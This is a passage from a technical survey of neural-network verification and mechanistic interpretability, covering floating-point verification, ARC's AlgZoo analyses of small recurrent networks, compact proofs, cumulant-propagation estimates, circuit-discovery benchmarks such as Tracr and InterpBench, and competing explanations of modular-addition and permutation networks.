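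For 2026 the organisers removed the tolerance on inputs. They ran each submitted input on an ordinary processor with fixed software versions and checked the outputs against the original specification. An input counted as a full counterexample if it broke the property without any tolerance. If the input was permitted but the outputs broke the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the result went into a separate class. The tool still earned full points, but the organisers couldn't use the result to penalise another tool's proof.

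Ladner and colleagues concede that this doesn't settle which answer is right. Their reference run also rounds, so its output can differ from what the network would give in exact arithmetic. Using one fixed environment makes the competition's decisions repeatable, but a counterexample very close to the boundary may still be valid in one software environment and invalid in another.

### Verifying the program itself

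Another response is to verify the program that runs the network, including every rounding step. Software verification tools already do this for other kinds of code. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) tested eight of these tools on 912 small C programs, ranging from single mathematical functions to complete networks with up to 170,000 parameters.

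The activation function SoftSign, for example, computes x / (|x| + 1). With real numbers, a larger input always gives a larger output. In 32-bit arithmetic, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, but an input of about 15.000003 gives about 0.9374999. A proof that the output never falls as the input grows would therefore hold for the real-valued function but not for the running program.

The team knew the right answer for each program in advance. They had built some programs to have a particular answer, and for simple functions they could test every input, since a 32-bit number has only about 4.3 billion possible values. On average, the tools gave a correct answer for 11% of the programs, a wrong one for 3%, and none for the rest, so roughly one in five of their answers was wrong.

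The largest network in the test had 170,000 parameters, but none of the tools could reliably check more than one layer at a time. α,β-CROWN handled the far larger VGG-16 by reasoning about it at a more abstract level. Manino and colleagues also gave the tools explicit code for functions such as tanh, in case missing definitions were holding them back, but this made little difference. Most of the tools improved considerably between 2023 and 2024, after the team released an earlier version of the benchmark.

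It may be easier to change the network's arithmetic than to verify every rounding step. Jia and Rinard point out that if all weights and activations are multiples of fixed steps, each exact sum is also a multiple of a known step. Suppose that step is 0.01 and rounding errors are always below 0.005. If the computed sum is 0.4703, the exact sum must be 0.47, and rounding to the nearest step recovers it regardless of the order of addition. In the most extreme case, where weights and activations take only two values, verifiers can be both sound and complete. When Jia and Rinard wrote, though, researchers had done much less work on robust training for such networks than for ordinary ones.

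## Explaining a trained network that finds the second-largest number

A proof that a classifier's label is stable doesn't explain how the network chose the label. Researchers who want a complete explanation work with much smaller networks than those in the verification competition. In January 2026 ARC released AlgZoo to show how small these networks have to be. Its networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters and do simple jobs, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. Other groups had tried to explain small networks completely, including some that do modular addition. ARC thinks the field is far from fully understanding most of the AlgZoo networks. The largest one that ARC believes it more or less understands has 32 parameters.

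For the second-largest task, we can compare ARC's handwritten weights directly with what training produced.

### A version written by hand

The networks for this task are recurrent, which means that they read the list one number at a time and update a small set of hidden units after each number. For a list x₀, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁, the network computes

h₀ = 0

hₜ₊₁ = ReLU(W·hₜ + u·xₜ)

scores = V·hₙ

Here h is the vector of hidden unit activations, and W, u and V are the weights, which are the same at every step. The network outputs one score for each position in the list, and its answer is the position with the highest score.

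The smallest version has two hidden units and reads two numbers. If we call the activations p and q, ARC's handwritten weights give

new p = ReLU(q − p + x)

new q = ReLU(p − q − x)

and the final scores are p − q for the first position and q − p for the second.

When the network reads the list (1, 2), both units start at 0. After the 1, p is 1 and q is 0. After the 2, p is ReLU(0 − 1 + 2) = 1 and q is ReLU(1 − 0 − 2) = 0. The scores are 1 and −1, so the network correctly picks the first position, since the second-largest of two numbers is the smaller one.

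We can also show that it works for every list. For any number a, ReLU(a) − ReLU(−a) = a, so each step replaces p − q with x − (p − q). After the first number, p − q equals x₀, and after the second it equals x₁ − x₀. The first position's score is positive exactly when the second number is larger.

### Ten trained weights

The ten weights in the trained version of this network have the same signs as the handwritten ones. ARC rescaled the hidden units to make the two input weights 1 and −1, which leaves the outputs unchanged. Each unit's weight on itself then lies between −1 and 0, and its weight on the other unit is at least 1. In the handwritten version, these weights are exactly −1 and 1.

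The trained network divides the plane of its two inputs into six wedges that meet at the origin. Within each wedge, the second position's score minus the first's is a·x₀ − b·x₁, where a and b are positive numbers that depend on the wedge. In four wedges, the relative sizes of a and b guarantee the right answer. The other two contain the line where the inputs are equal, and there the network is always right only if a equals b. Because a and b differ by about 1 part in 2,048, the network gives the wrong answer in a thin sliver beside the line. The sliver covers about 1/(2π × 2,048) of the plane, or 1 part in 13,000, which closely matches the error rate that ARC measured by running the network.

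In the handwritten version, a and b are exactly equal, so there is no sliver.

### What counts as an explanation

The sliver calculation is an example of what ARC calls a mechanistic estimate, which is based on the network's weights and which ARC accepts as an explanation. The calculation gives a reason for the result, which a count of right answers on random lists does not.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates the difference with a network whose average output should be 0 according to a simple argument. Suppose the network outputs 1 on each of a hundred sampled inputs. Sampling suggests that the average is close to 1. A mechanistic estimate can include the hundred observed outputs, but it must still predict an average of 0 for all the other inputs unless something in the network's structure gives a reason to change that prediction.

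ARC's more practical test of a mechanistic estimate compares its error with that of random sampling for the same amount of computing. The estimate for the ten-weight network passes easily, because it took only a few operations to get an error rate that would take tens of thousands of samples to measure. An estimate for a single network could be right by luck, so for larger networks ARC adds noise to the weights and averages the squared error over many noisy copies.

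Sampling is hard to beat on ordinary questions, but it can't measure very rare failures. *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a failure that happens only when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to detect it. Someone who knew the failure had this structure could measure each condition separately, using about three million runs in total, and multiply the probabilities.

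The stricter test is surprise accounting, which measures in bits how much luck an explanation leaves unexplained. An event with a probability of one half has 1 bit of surprise, and one with a probability of one in 2,048 has 11. The total is the surprise of the coincidences described in the explanation plus the surprise that remains once we accept the explanation.

ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* applies this to a circuit of logic gates with eight true-or-false inputs. The circuit outputs "true" for all 256 possible inputs. With no explanation, each output is treated as a coin flip that came up "true", so the total is 256 bits. The last gate is an OR, which outputs "true" three times out of four on random inputs. Stating this takes 1 bit and reduces the remaining surprise to about 106 bits, for a total of 107. The circuit's two halves also always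 give opposite answers, so one of them is always true. Checking this gate by gate takes 23 bits in total and leaves nothing unexplained.

For the ten-weight network, the total is about 40 bits:

- 14 bits for the signs of the ten weights and for whether each of the four weights between hidden units is larger or smaller than 1 in size
- 4 bits for which of a and b is larger in each of the four safe wedges
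- 22 bits for the near-equality of a and b in the other two wedges, at 11 bits each

ARC considers a network fully understood when this total is as low as the number of bits of selection that training applied to the weights. Nobody can measure that number exactly. But training probably had to push a and b close together to reach such high accuracy, so ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches it.

### From 32 to 432 parameters

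The next network has four hidden units, reads three numbers and is 98.5% accurate. Checking every region separately would no longer count as an explanation, because the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of steps. For a long list, such a check would carry more bits of surprise than the weights contain. ARC instead used approximate symmetries among the weights to treat many cases together. The resulting estimates are roughly as efficient as sampling, and ARC thinks it more or less understands the network, though it is less sure than with the smaller one. The analysis also led to handwritten weights that are 99.99% accurate.

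The third network has 16 hidden units and 432 parameters. It takes ten numbers as input and is 95.3% accurate. ARC looked for individual units whose function it could work out from the weights, and found five.

Two of them together keep track of the largest number so far, or zero if no number has been positive. If r and s are their activations, then approximately

new r = r + s

new s = ReLU(x − r − s)

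The first unit, r, stores the largest number seen before the latest one, and the second, s, stores the amount by which the latest number exceeds it. As the network reads 3, 1 and 5, the pair (r, s) goes from (0, 0) to (0, 3), then (3, 0), then (3, 2). The final values add up to 5, the largest of the three numbers.

A third unit computes ReLU(r − x). If the next number is 2, this unit outputs 3 − 2 = 1. Adding the 2 back gives 3, the largest number in the list 3, 1, 5, 2 without the 5. ARC calls this a leave-one-out maximum. Leaving out the largest number reduces the maximum to the second-largest number, here 3, while leaving out any other number doesn't change it, so the network could find the second-largest number by comparing these maxima. Another of the five units leaves out the number two places before the latest one, and the last measures how far the latest number is below the record.

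ARC extended this idea into a handwritten network with 22 hidden units, which calculates all ten leave-one-out maxima and is 99% accurate. The evidence doesn't suggest that the trained network runs a rougher version of the same algorithm. The trained network has only 16 hidden units, so the two networks' units can't correspond one to one, and ARC found no counterpart for most of the trained units. Most of the 11 units that ARC hadn't explained are densely connected to the others, which makes it hard to study a few of them in isolation. Even the descriptions of the five explained units are approximate, and the errors grow as the units become more complex. ARC could not turn its partial understanding into a good estimate of the trained network's 95.3% accuracy.

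A handwritten network that does the same task shows only that its algorithm is one possible solution. Training can find different solutions even when the architecture, task and accuracy are the same. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examines 30 recurrent networks trained to report whether a string of binary digits has contained an odd or even number of ones so far. All are 100% accurate, but the smallest group of hidden units that carries the answer, by the paper's threshold, has two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

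### Attempts since January

ARC posed an open challenge to estimate the 432-parameter network's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as sampling does. Running the network on ten thousand random lists gives its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points and takes roughly 29 million multiplications, which a laptop can do in a fraction of a second. ARC would still consider matching that efficiency a major research breakthrough, because the same method might also work where sampling fails.

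Martin Keane published a partial analysis in the comments on ARC's announcement. He found that switching off almost any hidden unit sharply reduced accuracy, so the network seems to depend on all 16. When he set every input except the two largest to zero, accuracy rose to 100%. This suggests interference from the other eight numbers causes the network's errors. He also found that the hidden units encode the answer differently depending on whether the second-largest number comes before or after the largest.

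Keane then worked out which units are active at each step after a large number arrives. Once that pattern is fixed, the rest of the computation is linear. This gives a formula for the final state, and much of the network's behaviour follows from this formula. But the formula needs a separate case for each pair of positions, and Keane wasn't sure it met ARC's requirements. None of the later posts ARC had listed by late September 2026 announces a solution.

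### Turning an explanation into a proof

Approximation errors cause even more trouble when researchers want a guarantee. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. They aimed to prove a minimum accuracy over all 16.8 million possible lists, a much broader property than the local robustness of an image classifier.

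The transformers all work in nearly the same way. A single attention head attends more to larger numbers, and the network then copies the number that gets the most attention. Each increase of 1 in a number's value multiplies its attention by about 3.4. The transformers are 99.92% accurate on average.

The simplest proof runs a transformer on every list. It gives the exact accuracy but takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations, or 140 trillion. Gross and colleagues used their understanding of the network to find shorter proofs. One relies on attention taking a weighted average. Consider the list 5, 40, 12, 20, where the answer is 40 and the 5 and 12 are distractors. If the network is right when both distractors are 5s and when both are 12s, it must also be right when they are mixed. The proof therefore needs to check only lists with one kind of distractor. It takes about 2²⁵ operations, roughly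 four million times fewer, and guarantees an average accuracy of at least 95.3%.

Even shorter proofs treat all sufficiently small distractors as if each were the most harmful one, and bound different parts of the network separately. The best of these takes about 2²¹ operations but guarantees only 70.2% accuracy. The transformers are just as accurate as before, so the difference between 70.2% and 99.92% comes entirely from what the proof fails to capture.

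Gross and colleagues also measured how much each proof leaves unexplained by counting the numbers someone would still have to look up if the proof's assumptions about the network's structure were right. The full check leaves about a billion, and the proof based on single distractors leaves about 16,000. Across 102 proof strategies, shorter proofs tended to rely on more understanding of the network. More accurate explanations also gave better guarantees. For proofs that treat the attention scores as a single "larger number, more attention" pattern, the guarantee was higher for transformers that fit the pattern more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using compact proofs to score explanations from other methods, because an inaccurate explanation leads to a weak guarantee and an unnecessarily complicated one leads to a long proof.

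A serious weakness of this scoring method is that a correct explanation can also give a weak guarantee. The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices (tables of numbers). In the product, the "larger number, more attention" pattern is about 620 times stronger than the next strongest pattern, so ignoring everything else causes little error. To save computation, Gross and colleagues tried simplifying each matrix separately instead of multiplying them. A proof then has to assume that the small parts dropped from the four matrices combine in the worst possible way. The resulting bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed nothing useful.

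Interval arithmetic loses precision in a similar way, but in that case a better method can track the shared input. Gross and colleagues suspect that many networks have no short explanation for why the leftovers don't accumulate, because the leftovers have no particular relation to one another. It is hard to prove that something has no pattern.

### Estimates that assume no pattern

ARC, which funded the compact-proofs work, concluded that guarantees of this kind are unworkable for large networks in the long run. Its alternative is to assume that quantities are unrelated unless someone has found a relation between them. Mathematicians already do this when they estimate that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, which nobody has proved, because nobody has found a pattern that suggests otherwise. ARC applied this approach to the same max-finding transformer, following roughly the same steps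 as the single-distractor proof but estimating the leftovers instead of assuming the worst. These estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' guarantees were.

However, such an estimate can be wrong, and it may need revising if someone finds a new pattern. It could easily miss a deliberately hidden pattern, such as the switch that Zombori and colleagues built into a digit classifier.

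Assuming that a network has no pattern works best when it has none. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary layered networks with random weights, like those at the start of training. Their method uses a particular network's weights to estimate its average output over random inputs drawn from a bell curve, without running the network.

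If a unit computes ReLU(0.6x + 0.8y), where x and y are independent draws from the standard normal distribution, its average activation is about 0.40. The weighted sum also has a standard normal distribution, because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1, and the average of ReLU over that distribution is 1/√(2π).

In deeper layers, the sums no longer follow a bell curve exactly. The method, called cumulant propagation, describes them with statistics called cumulants. First-order cumulants are the averages of the activations, and second-order cumulants measure how much they vary and how they vary together. Third-order and higher cumulants measure departures from a bell curve, and are zero for an exact bell curve. The method starts with the cumulants of the inputs and works through the network layer by layer. It can calculate exactly how multiplying by the weights changes the cumulants. At each activation function,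 it uses an approximation that leaves out cumulants above a chosen order. The omitted terms are usually small in a wide network with random weights.

For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method was more efficient than sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases, it reached the same error with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. With two hidden layers, the advantage was about a thousandfold. The method was especially good at estimating rare events. Using about as much arithmetic as 5,695 samples require, it estimated probabilities near 1 in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%. That many samples would usually include no such event.

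Wu and colleagues also proved that, for a fixed number of layers, the advantage over sampling grows in proportion to the network's width. The theorem requires a small enough error target and polynomial activation functions. This excludes ReLU, but the experiments with ReLU networks followed the predicted pattern.

The method does worse as networks get deeper or narrower. With eight hidden layers of 256 units, the version that tracks fourth-order cumulants was less efficient than sampling. In narrow networks, tracking more cumulants could increase the error. The comparisons count arithmetic operations rather than running time. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the method often takes longer than sampling in practice, because nobody has seriously optimised the code for real hardware.

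### Why training breaks the assumption

Training adjusts weights together to produce a particular result, so it can create the kind of relation that cumulant propagation leaves out. ARC expects that specific high-order cumulants can become much more important in a trained network. A method that drops cumulants above third order, for example, could then miss a pattern the network depends on.

In their one experiment that involved training, Wu and colleagues used their estimates in place of sampled data to train a network with 8 units per layer to imitate a random network with 16. This worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suggest the method may become less reliable as the weights stop being random, though they did not test this explanation separately.

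ARC's proposals for trained networks are still conjectures. One idea is to divide the weights into a structured part, which training selected, and a random part, for which the present method would work. Finding the structured part would probably require a record of the training process. ARC imagines a second algorithm that would run alongside training and update a list of important patterns after each adjustment to the weights, but nobody has yet found an update rule that works. ARC compares the plan to a proof by induction, in which random networks are the starting case and this update is the step that carries the result forward.

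The closest attempt, *Competing with sampling*, studies networks with a single, very wide hidden layer, where only the weights after that layer are trained. ARC reports substantial progress but no full solution. It did not expect cumulant propagation to work even for these networks, because the largest cumulants need not be the low-order ones. Instead, the new method receives a description of the trained weights' structure as advice, which ARC believes an algorithm could learn during training. The remaining difficulty is summing an infinite series of terms efficiently.

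AlgZoo's 432-parameter network is a poor match for the random-network results in other ways too. It has only 16 hidden units and applies them ten times in a row, which makes it narrow and deep. It reuses the same weights at every step. ARC expects this reuse to make even random recurrent networks much harder to analyse, because it allows complicated structure to arise by chance.

A contest ARC launched in 2026, with at least $100,000 in prizes, also uses random networks. AIcrowd, which runs the contest, calls methods for trained networks the ultimate goal and "remarkably hard".

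In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, separates two assumptions behind this work. He thinks it very likely that every trained network's behaviour has a good explanation, but he gives less than even odds that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network. He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. For now, he writes, the only way to learn how often a language model solves a given type of maths problem is to run it and count.

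## Finding circuits in compiled, semi-synthetic and trained networks

Nobody has yet fully explained a network with 432 parameters, so much of the research on larger models has the more limited goal of finding a circuit, the part of a network that carries out a particular computation. Knowing the circuit narrows the search for an explanation of how each component works, but doesn't provide one.

Circuit discovery uses experiments to find the parts of a network that produce a given behavior. Researchers change one component's activation, let the rest of the network run, and measure how much the output changes. They keep the components that affect the output and drop the others. In a transformer, a component is usually an attention head or a feedforward layer.

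### A network with three components

Suppose a network should output 3x + 2. Component A computes 3x, component B always outputs 2, and component C computes 5x. The network adds A and B and ignores C.

When x is 1, the output is 5. We can test each component by replacing its activation with the one it would have if x were 4, leaving everything else unchanged. Replacing A's activation raises the output to 14. Replacing B's changes nothing because B outputs 2 for every x, and replacing C's changes nothing because the network doesn't use it. By this test, called an interchange intervention, only A is in the circuit.

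Setting activations to zero gives a different circuit. Zeroing A lowers the output from 5 to 2, and zeroing B lowers it to 3, so the circuit includes both. Both results are valid. Only A's response to the input matters, but both A and B are necessary for the right output. Replacing an activation with its average over many inputs, another common method, would leave B out again.

Redundancy causes a different problem. If two components both compute 3x and the network uses whichever is larger, setting either one to zero changes nothing when x is positive. A method that tests components separately would drop both, although the network needs at least one of them.

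Even a small transformer has many connections between components, so researchers have automated the search for circuits. ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) works backwards from the output and removes each connection whose effect falls below a threshold. Subnetwork probing trains a mask that switches components on or off, with a penalty for leaving them on. Edge attribution patching estimates the effect of every connection at once from gradients, which measure how fast the output changes when an activation changes slightly. A refined version uses gradients at several points between the original activation and its replacement, because a gradient at a single point can be misleading.

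Each method can rank the connections by how likely they are to be in the circuit. The usual score is the chance that a random connection from the true circuit ranks above a random one from outside it. A perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Researchers need to know the true circuit to calculate this score.

### Compiling a program into weights

One way to know a network's circuit is to write it yourself. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a readable program into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to things a transformer can do.

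One example program calculates, at each position in a string, the fraction of letters so far that are x. It marks every x with 1 and every other letter with 0. Then, for each position, it selects that position and all earlier ones and averages their marks. For the string "xacx", the marks are 1, 0, 0 and 1, and the fractions are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.

Tracr first works out which values each variable in the program can take, then translates each operation separately. The marking step becomes a block of ordinary units that works as a lookup table. The selecting and averaging steps become one attention head, which spreads its attention evenly over the selected positions so that its weighted sum is an average. Finally, Tracr arranges these pieces in layers and fills in the weights.

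The pieces pass information through the residual stream, a list of numbers at each position that every layer can read and add to. Tracr reserves separate places in this list for each variable. The compiled example has 14 numbers per position: 12 describe the input, one holds the mark and one holds the answer. Anyone who knows the program can label all 14 and follow the calculation.

Trained transformers are rarely this tidy. They often store many features in overlapping directions (superposition), while most of a compiled network's weights and activations are zero. A discovery method could do well on compiled networks by exploiting this tidiness. Lindner and colleagues therefore advise treating success on them as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation of a technique". They also note that a method may fail the test unfairly because it relies on some property of trained networks that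 compiled ones lack.

Compressing the residual stream into fewer numbers was an attempt to make the networks more realistic. Training adjusted only the compression, not the compiled weights. The letter-counting network worked essentially as well with 6 numbers per position as with 14. The compression had discarded the numbers that recorded which letters other than x were present, because the task doesn't need them.

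A compressed network that sorts numbers also reached almost perfect accuracy, but it no longer followed the program exactly, so even this limited amount of training had made the answer key unreliable. The original network had one entry for each possible position and stored a number's target position by switching on the matching entry. The compressed version seemed to store the position as the size of a single entry. The average similarity between the two networks' layer outputs stayed around 0.8, where 1 would mean that they pointed in the same direction.

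### Training a network to contain a known circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained new transformers from scratch to follow known circuits, aiming for weights that still look natural. *INTERPBENCH* collects 86 of these networks, which it calls semi-synthetic, and 85 of them implement Tracr programs.

The training builds on an earlier method that assigns each step of the program to a component of the network. The training algorithm picks two inputs and performs the same interchange intervention on the program and the network. If the outputs differ, it adjusts the network's weights to reduce the difference.

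This method never tests the components that have no step assigned to them. Take the program 3x + 2 again, and suppose that it is a single step assigned to component A. A network could learn the following:

A = 3x + 2

B = x

C = −x

output = A + B + C

B and C cancel, so the output is always right. If x is 1 and we give A its activation for x = 4, the network outputs 14, as the program does. But if we give B alone its activation for x = 4, the output changes from 5 to 8, so B affects the output even though the supposed circuit leaves it out.

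Gupta and colleagues added interventions on the unassigned components and a penalty whenever an intervention changes the output. In the example, training would push B and C towards constant values. A later version intervenes on several unassigned components at once, so that one can't act as a backup for another.

The result depends on the intervention, as it did for the component that always outputs 2. One network compares the shares of opening and closing brackets. When the team replaced the activations of components outside its circuit with those from another input, the output barely changed. When they set these activations to zero instead, half of the components changed the output at least 75% of the time. The training allows a component outside the circuit to contribute a constant, and zeroing the component removes that constant. The team concedes that the circuits may not be entirely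 true, though many researchers already consider zeroing unreliable because it can produce activations that never occur in normal use.

Simultaneously replacing everything outside the circuit with averages is a harsher test. Accuracy afterwards ranged from 63% to 100% on the 14 classification tasks examined. On one of the two tasks with numerical answers, it fell to zero, although most of that network's answers were still within 0.25 of the original ones. So even in these networks, the known circuit is a somewhat imprecise ground truth.

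The semi-synthetic network's weights look like those of an ordinarily trained network. For one task, the distance between the two weight distributions was 0.16, while the compiled network's distance from the trained one was 6.87. The measure is zero when two distributions are identical.

Semi-synthetic networks also behaved more like ordinary networks than compiled ones did in circuit discovery. The team ran ACDC at many thresholds, removed the parts it rejected, and measured the remaining accuracy. Across five tasks, the accuracies for semi-synthetic networks had an average correlation of 0.80 with those for ordinary networks, compared with 0.57 for compiled networks.

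### How the scores change

ACDC's score for finding the right components was at least as high on the compiled networks as on the semi-synthetic ones for almost every task, and its score for finding the right connections was at least as high for all but five. The two versions implement the same programs, so the difference in scores comes from how the networks carry them out.

An earlier evaluation on a few tasks, some compiled with Tracr, found no significant difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing, but ACDC was clearly better on 16 semi-synthetic networks. If the two methods were equally good, a difference this large would arise by chance about four times in 10,000. Plain edge attribution patching performed worst, while its refined version did not differ significantly from ACDC.

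This ranking may not hold for other networks. Gupta and colleagues found that their networks had very small gradients, possibly because training continued until the networks passed every intervention test on held-out data. Subnetwork probing and edge attribution patching both rely on gradients, so their low scores may partly reflect this unusual training. This also weakens the team's argument that a method that fails on these small networks will fail on the best language models, because the failure could come from a peculiarity that the larger models lack.

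### The same task in GPT-2

One of the 86 networks can be compared with an ordinary language model. It completes sentences such as "When Anna and Ben left, Ben gave the keys to", where the answer is the name that appears only once. Wang and colleagues had earlier worked out by hand a circuit for this task in the smaller version of GPT-2, and other researchers used that circuit as an answer key for automated methods. Gupta and colleagues trained a small transformer to contain a simplified version of that circuit.

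In the semi-synthetic network, replacing the activation of a typical component inside the circuit with its activation from another sentence changed the answer 99% of the time. Replacing the activation of a component outside the circuit changed it at most 0.1% of the time. Gupta and colleagues then ran this test on GPT-2 with 10,000 sentences. The typical component inside the circuit changed the answer 1.4% of the time, and the typical component outside it 0.8%. Some components outside the circuit had larger effects than some inside it.

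These figures leave out one component, the block of ordinary units in GPT-2's first layer. It changed the answer 99.9% of the time, but Wang and colleagues had not studied it, so the answer key doesn't include it. A discovery method that correctly reported its large effect would get a lower score.

The low figures for the other components show that agreement with a hand-found circuit is weak evidence that a method works. Wang and colleagues could still be right about the circuit, because GPT-2 may spread the work across many components or have backups, so that replacing any one component does little damage. Testing one component at a time separates the circuit from everything else almost perfectly in the semi-synthetic network but not in GPT-2, where researchers have no known correct circuit to check the disputed cases against.

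### Two ways to add on a clock

Knowing a network's task is not enough to know its algorithm, though researchers sometimes assume it is. Modular addition, which wraps around as on a clock (three hours after 10 is 1), became a popular test case partly because it seemed to support this assumption. Nanda and colleagues found that a small transformer trained on it used what amounts to a clock face. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) later found, in *The Clock and the Pizza*, that similar networks often use a different algorithm.

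Both algorithms place the numbers evenly around a circle. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30°, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The Clock algorithm adds the angles to get 390°, a full turn plus 30°, which is the position of 1. It gives each candidate answer c a score of

cos(w(a + b − c))

where a and b are the inputs and w is the angle between consecutive numbers. The score is highest when c is the right answer. Adding angles in this way requires the network to multiply coordinates of the two points, which attention can do.

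The Pizza algorithm takes the point halfway between the two numbers. For 10 and 3, the midpoint is inside the circle at 15°. Doubling the angle gives 30°, the position of 1 again. A midpoint on the opposite side of the centre, at 195°, would give the same answer, since twice 195° is 390°, the same position as 30°. The network therefore only has to compute which line through the centre the midpoint is on. It can do this with absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLU units.

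The method fails when the inputs are opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the circle, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 10. The Pizza score includes a factor that shrinks to zero in these cases:

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

This factor can be used to tell the two algorithms apart. Zhong and colleagues trained one transformer with ordinary attention and one with attention fixed to weight both inputs equally. Both learned to add numbers from 0 to 58, wrapping around at 59. In the network with fixed attention, the score for the right answer depended strongly on the distance between the inputs, as the Pizza formula predicts. When they kept only one of that network's circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula about 75%.

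A single circle gave the right answer for only 32.8% of inputs, while three circles together gave it for 91.4%. Each circle arranges the numbers in a different order, so two numbers that are opposite on one circle may be close together on another. The full network combines several imperfect copies of the algorithm and gets every answer right.

Networks that mixed fixed and ordinary attention switched from Pizza to Clock once the proportion of ordinary attention reached a certain point, and wider networks needed a higher proportion to switch. All of the networks compared were 100% accurate on held-out examples, so their answers alone would not reveal which algorithm they used.

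The two well-understood algorithms describe a minority of the solutions that training produced. Among one-layer transformers with perfect accuracy, 34% arranged the numbers in circles closely enough to meet the team's strict threshold. Among those with two to four layers, 6% to 12% did. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve. Zhong and colleagues left these networks for later study.

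Whether Clock and Pizza count as different algorithms depends on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from several pieces of partial information. In a Pizza network that adds numbers from 0 to 58, one group of units responds to numbers about four apart, so a unit that is strongly active for 20 is also active for 16 and 24. Other groups use different spacings, and together the groups identify one answer. Once the numbers are suitably reordered, units from the two kinds of network look almost the same. An explanation at this level covers more networks, but it doesn't predict that Pizza networks will have trouble with opposite inputs.

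Quirke and Barez, cited in *Clustering and Alignment* (2024), found that a transformer trained to add long numbers processes the digits in parallel and uses different algorithms for different digit positions. Such a transformer learns only arithmetic, so it is poor evidence about language models, which learn to add while learning to predict text.

### Two explanations of the same permutations

In modular addition, different networks had different algorithms. For a related task, two teams studied the same kind of network and reported different algorithms.

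The network has one hidden layer. Given two of the 120 possible shuffles of five cards, it has to name the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing the first and then the second.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) concluded that a network that combines two shuffles does so by multiplying matrices. Each shuffle can be represented by a matrix, a table of numbers, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined shuffle. In this account, the network looks up the matrices for its two inputs, multiplies them, and compares the product with the matrix for every possible answer, which gives the correct answer the highest score.

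The evidence for the explanation looked strong. Two families of tables explained 84.8% of the variation in the network's output scores. Removing the parts that were essential according to the explanation badly damaged performance, while removing the rest did no harm. Replacing the hidden units' activations with exact entries from the predicted product reduced the network's error measure by 70%.

Networks can use different families of tables, and Chughtai and colleagues found that 50 networks differing only in their random starting weights did not all use the same ones. They concluded that studying one network is not enough to understand others trained on the same task.

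Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the setup and reached a completely different conclusion. They found that almost every hidden unit received only a few distinct values from each input. One unit, for example, helps determine whether the combined shuffle moves the card in place 5 to place 1. That happens only if the first shuffle moves the card from place 5 to some intermediate place and the second moves it from there to place 1.

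The unit assigns the five possible intermediate places the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. It adds the value for the second shuffle and subtracts the value for the first. Suppose the first shuffle moves the card from place 5 to place 2, and the second moves the card in place 2 to place 1. Both values are 2, so they cancel. If the second shuffle instead moves the card in place 4 to place 1, the sum is −2 − 2 = −4, which rules out the combined move.

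A ReLU turns −4 into zero, the same output as for a match, so the network needs another unit with the signs reversed. One of the two units is active whenever the combined shuffle certainly doesn't make that move. With 25 such facts, one for each pair of places, the network can identify the shuffle by elimination. Stander and colleagues also supported their account with interventions.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both teams had missed. The matrices in Chughtai and colleagues' account move a small set of points onto one another. For shuffles of four cards, these points can be the corners of a tetrahedron. Each hidden unit measures how far along a particular line one of the points lands. Since the point can only land on a corner, the measurement has at most four values. This structure explains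 both the matrices and the distinct values that Stander and colleagues saw.

The team then turned their combined explanation into a compact proof of accuracy, the test that Gross and colleagues had developed for max-finding transformers. For 45% of the five-card networks, the proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy and ran three times faster than checking every pair of shuffles. With only the two earlier explanations, the team couldn't get any useful guarantee without checking every pair. The interventions had shown that the earlier explanations captured something real, but not that they were complete. Even with the combined explanation, more than half of the networks didn't get the 95% guarantee.

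### A labelling function the network may not have learned

Researchers chose to study modular addition and shuffles partly because they have neat mathematical structure. Stephen Casper, an interpretability researcher, wanted to see what happens when the people explaining a network can't choose the problem. For his second challenge, he trained a one-layer transformer to label pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 112 as 0 or 1. He published the network but kept the labelling function secret, and asked people to find both the function and the mechanism the network used.

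The function combined several curved and straight boundaries, such as the line where the two numbers add up to 133. The network gave the right label for 98.6% of all 12,769 pairs.

Two researchers worked on the network for about 24 hours and reported that it had mostly memorised the shape of the labelled regions. In their account, it computes two quantities, each the sum of a number looked up for the first input and a number looked up for the second, and outputs 1 if both exceed their thresholds. To test this explanation, they replaced activations at random in every way that should make no difference if it were correct. Performance stayed at about 94%.

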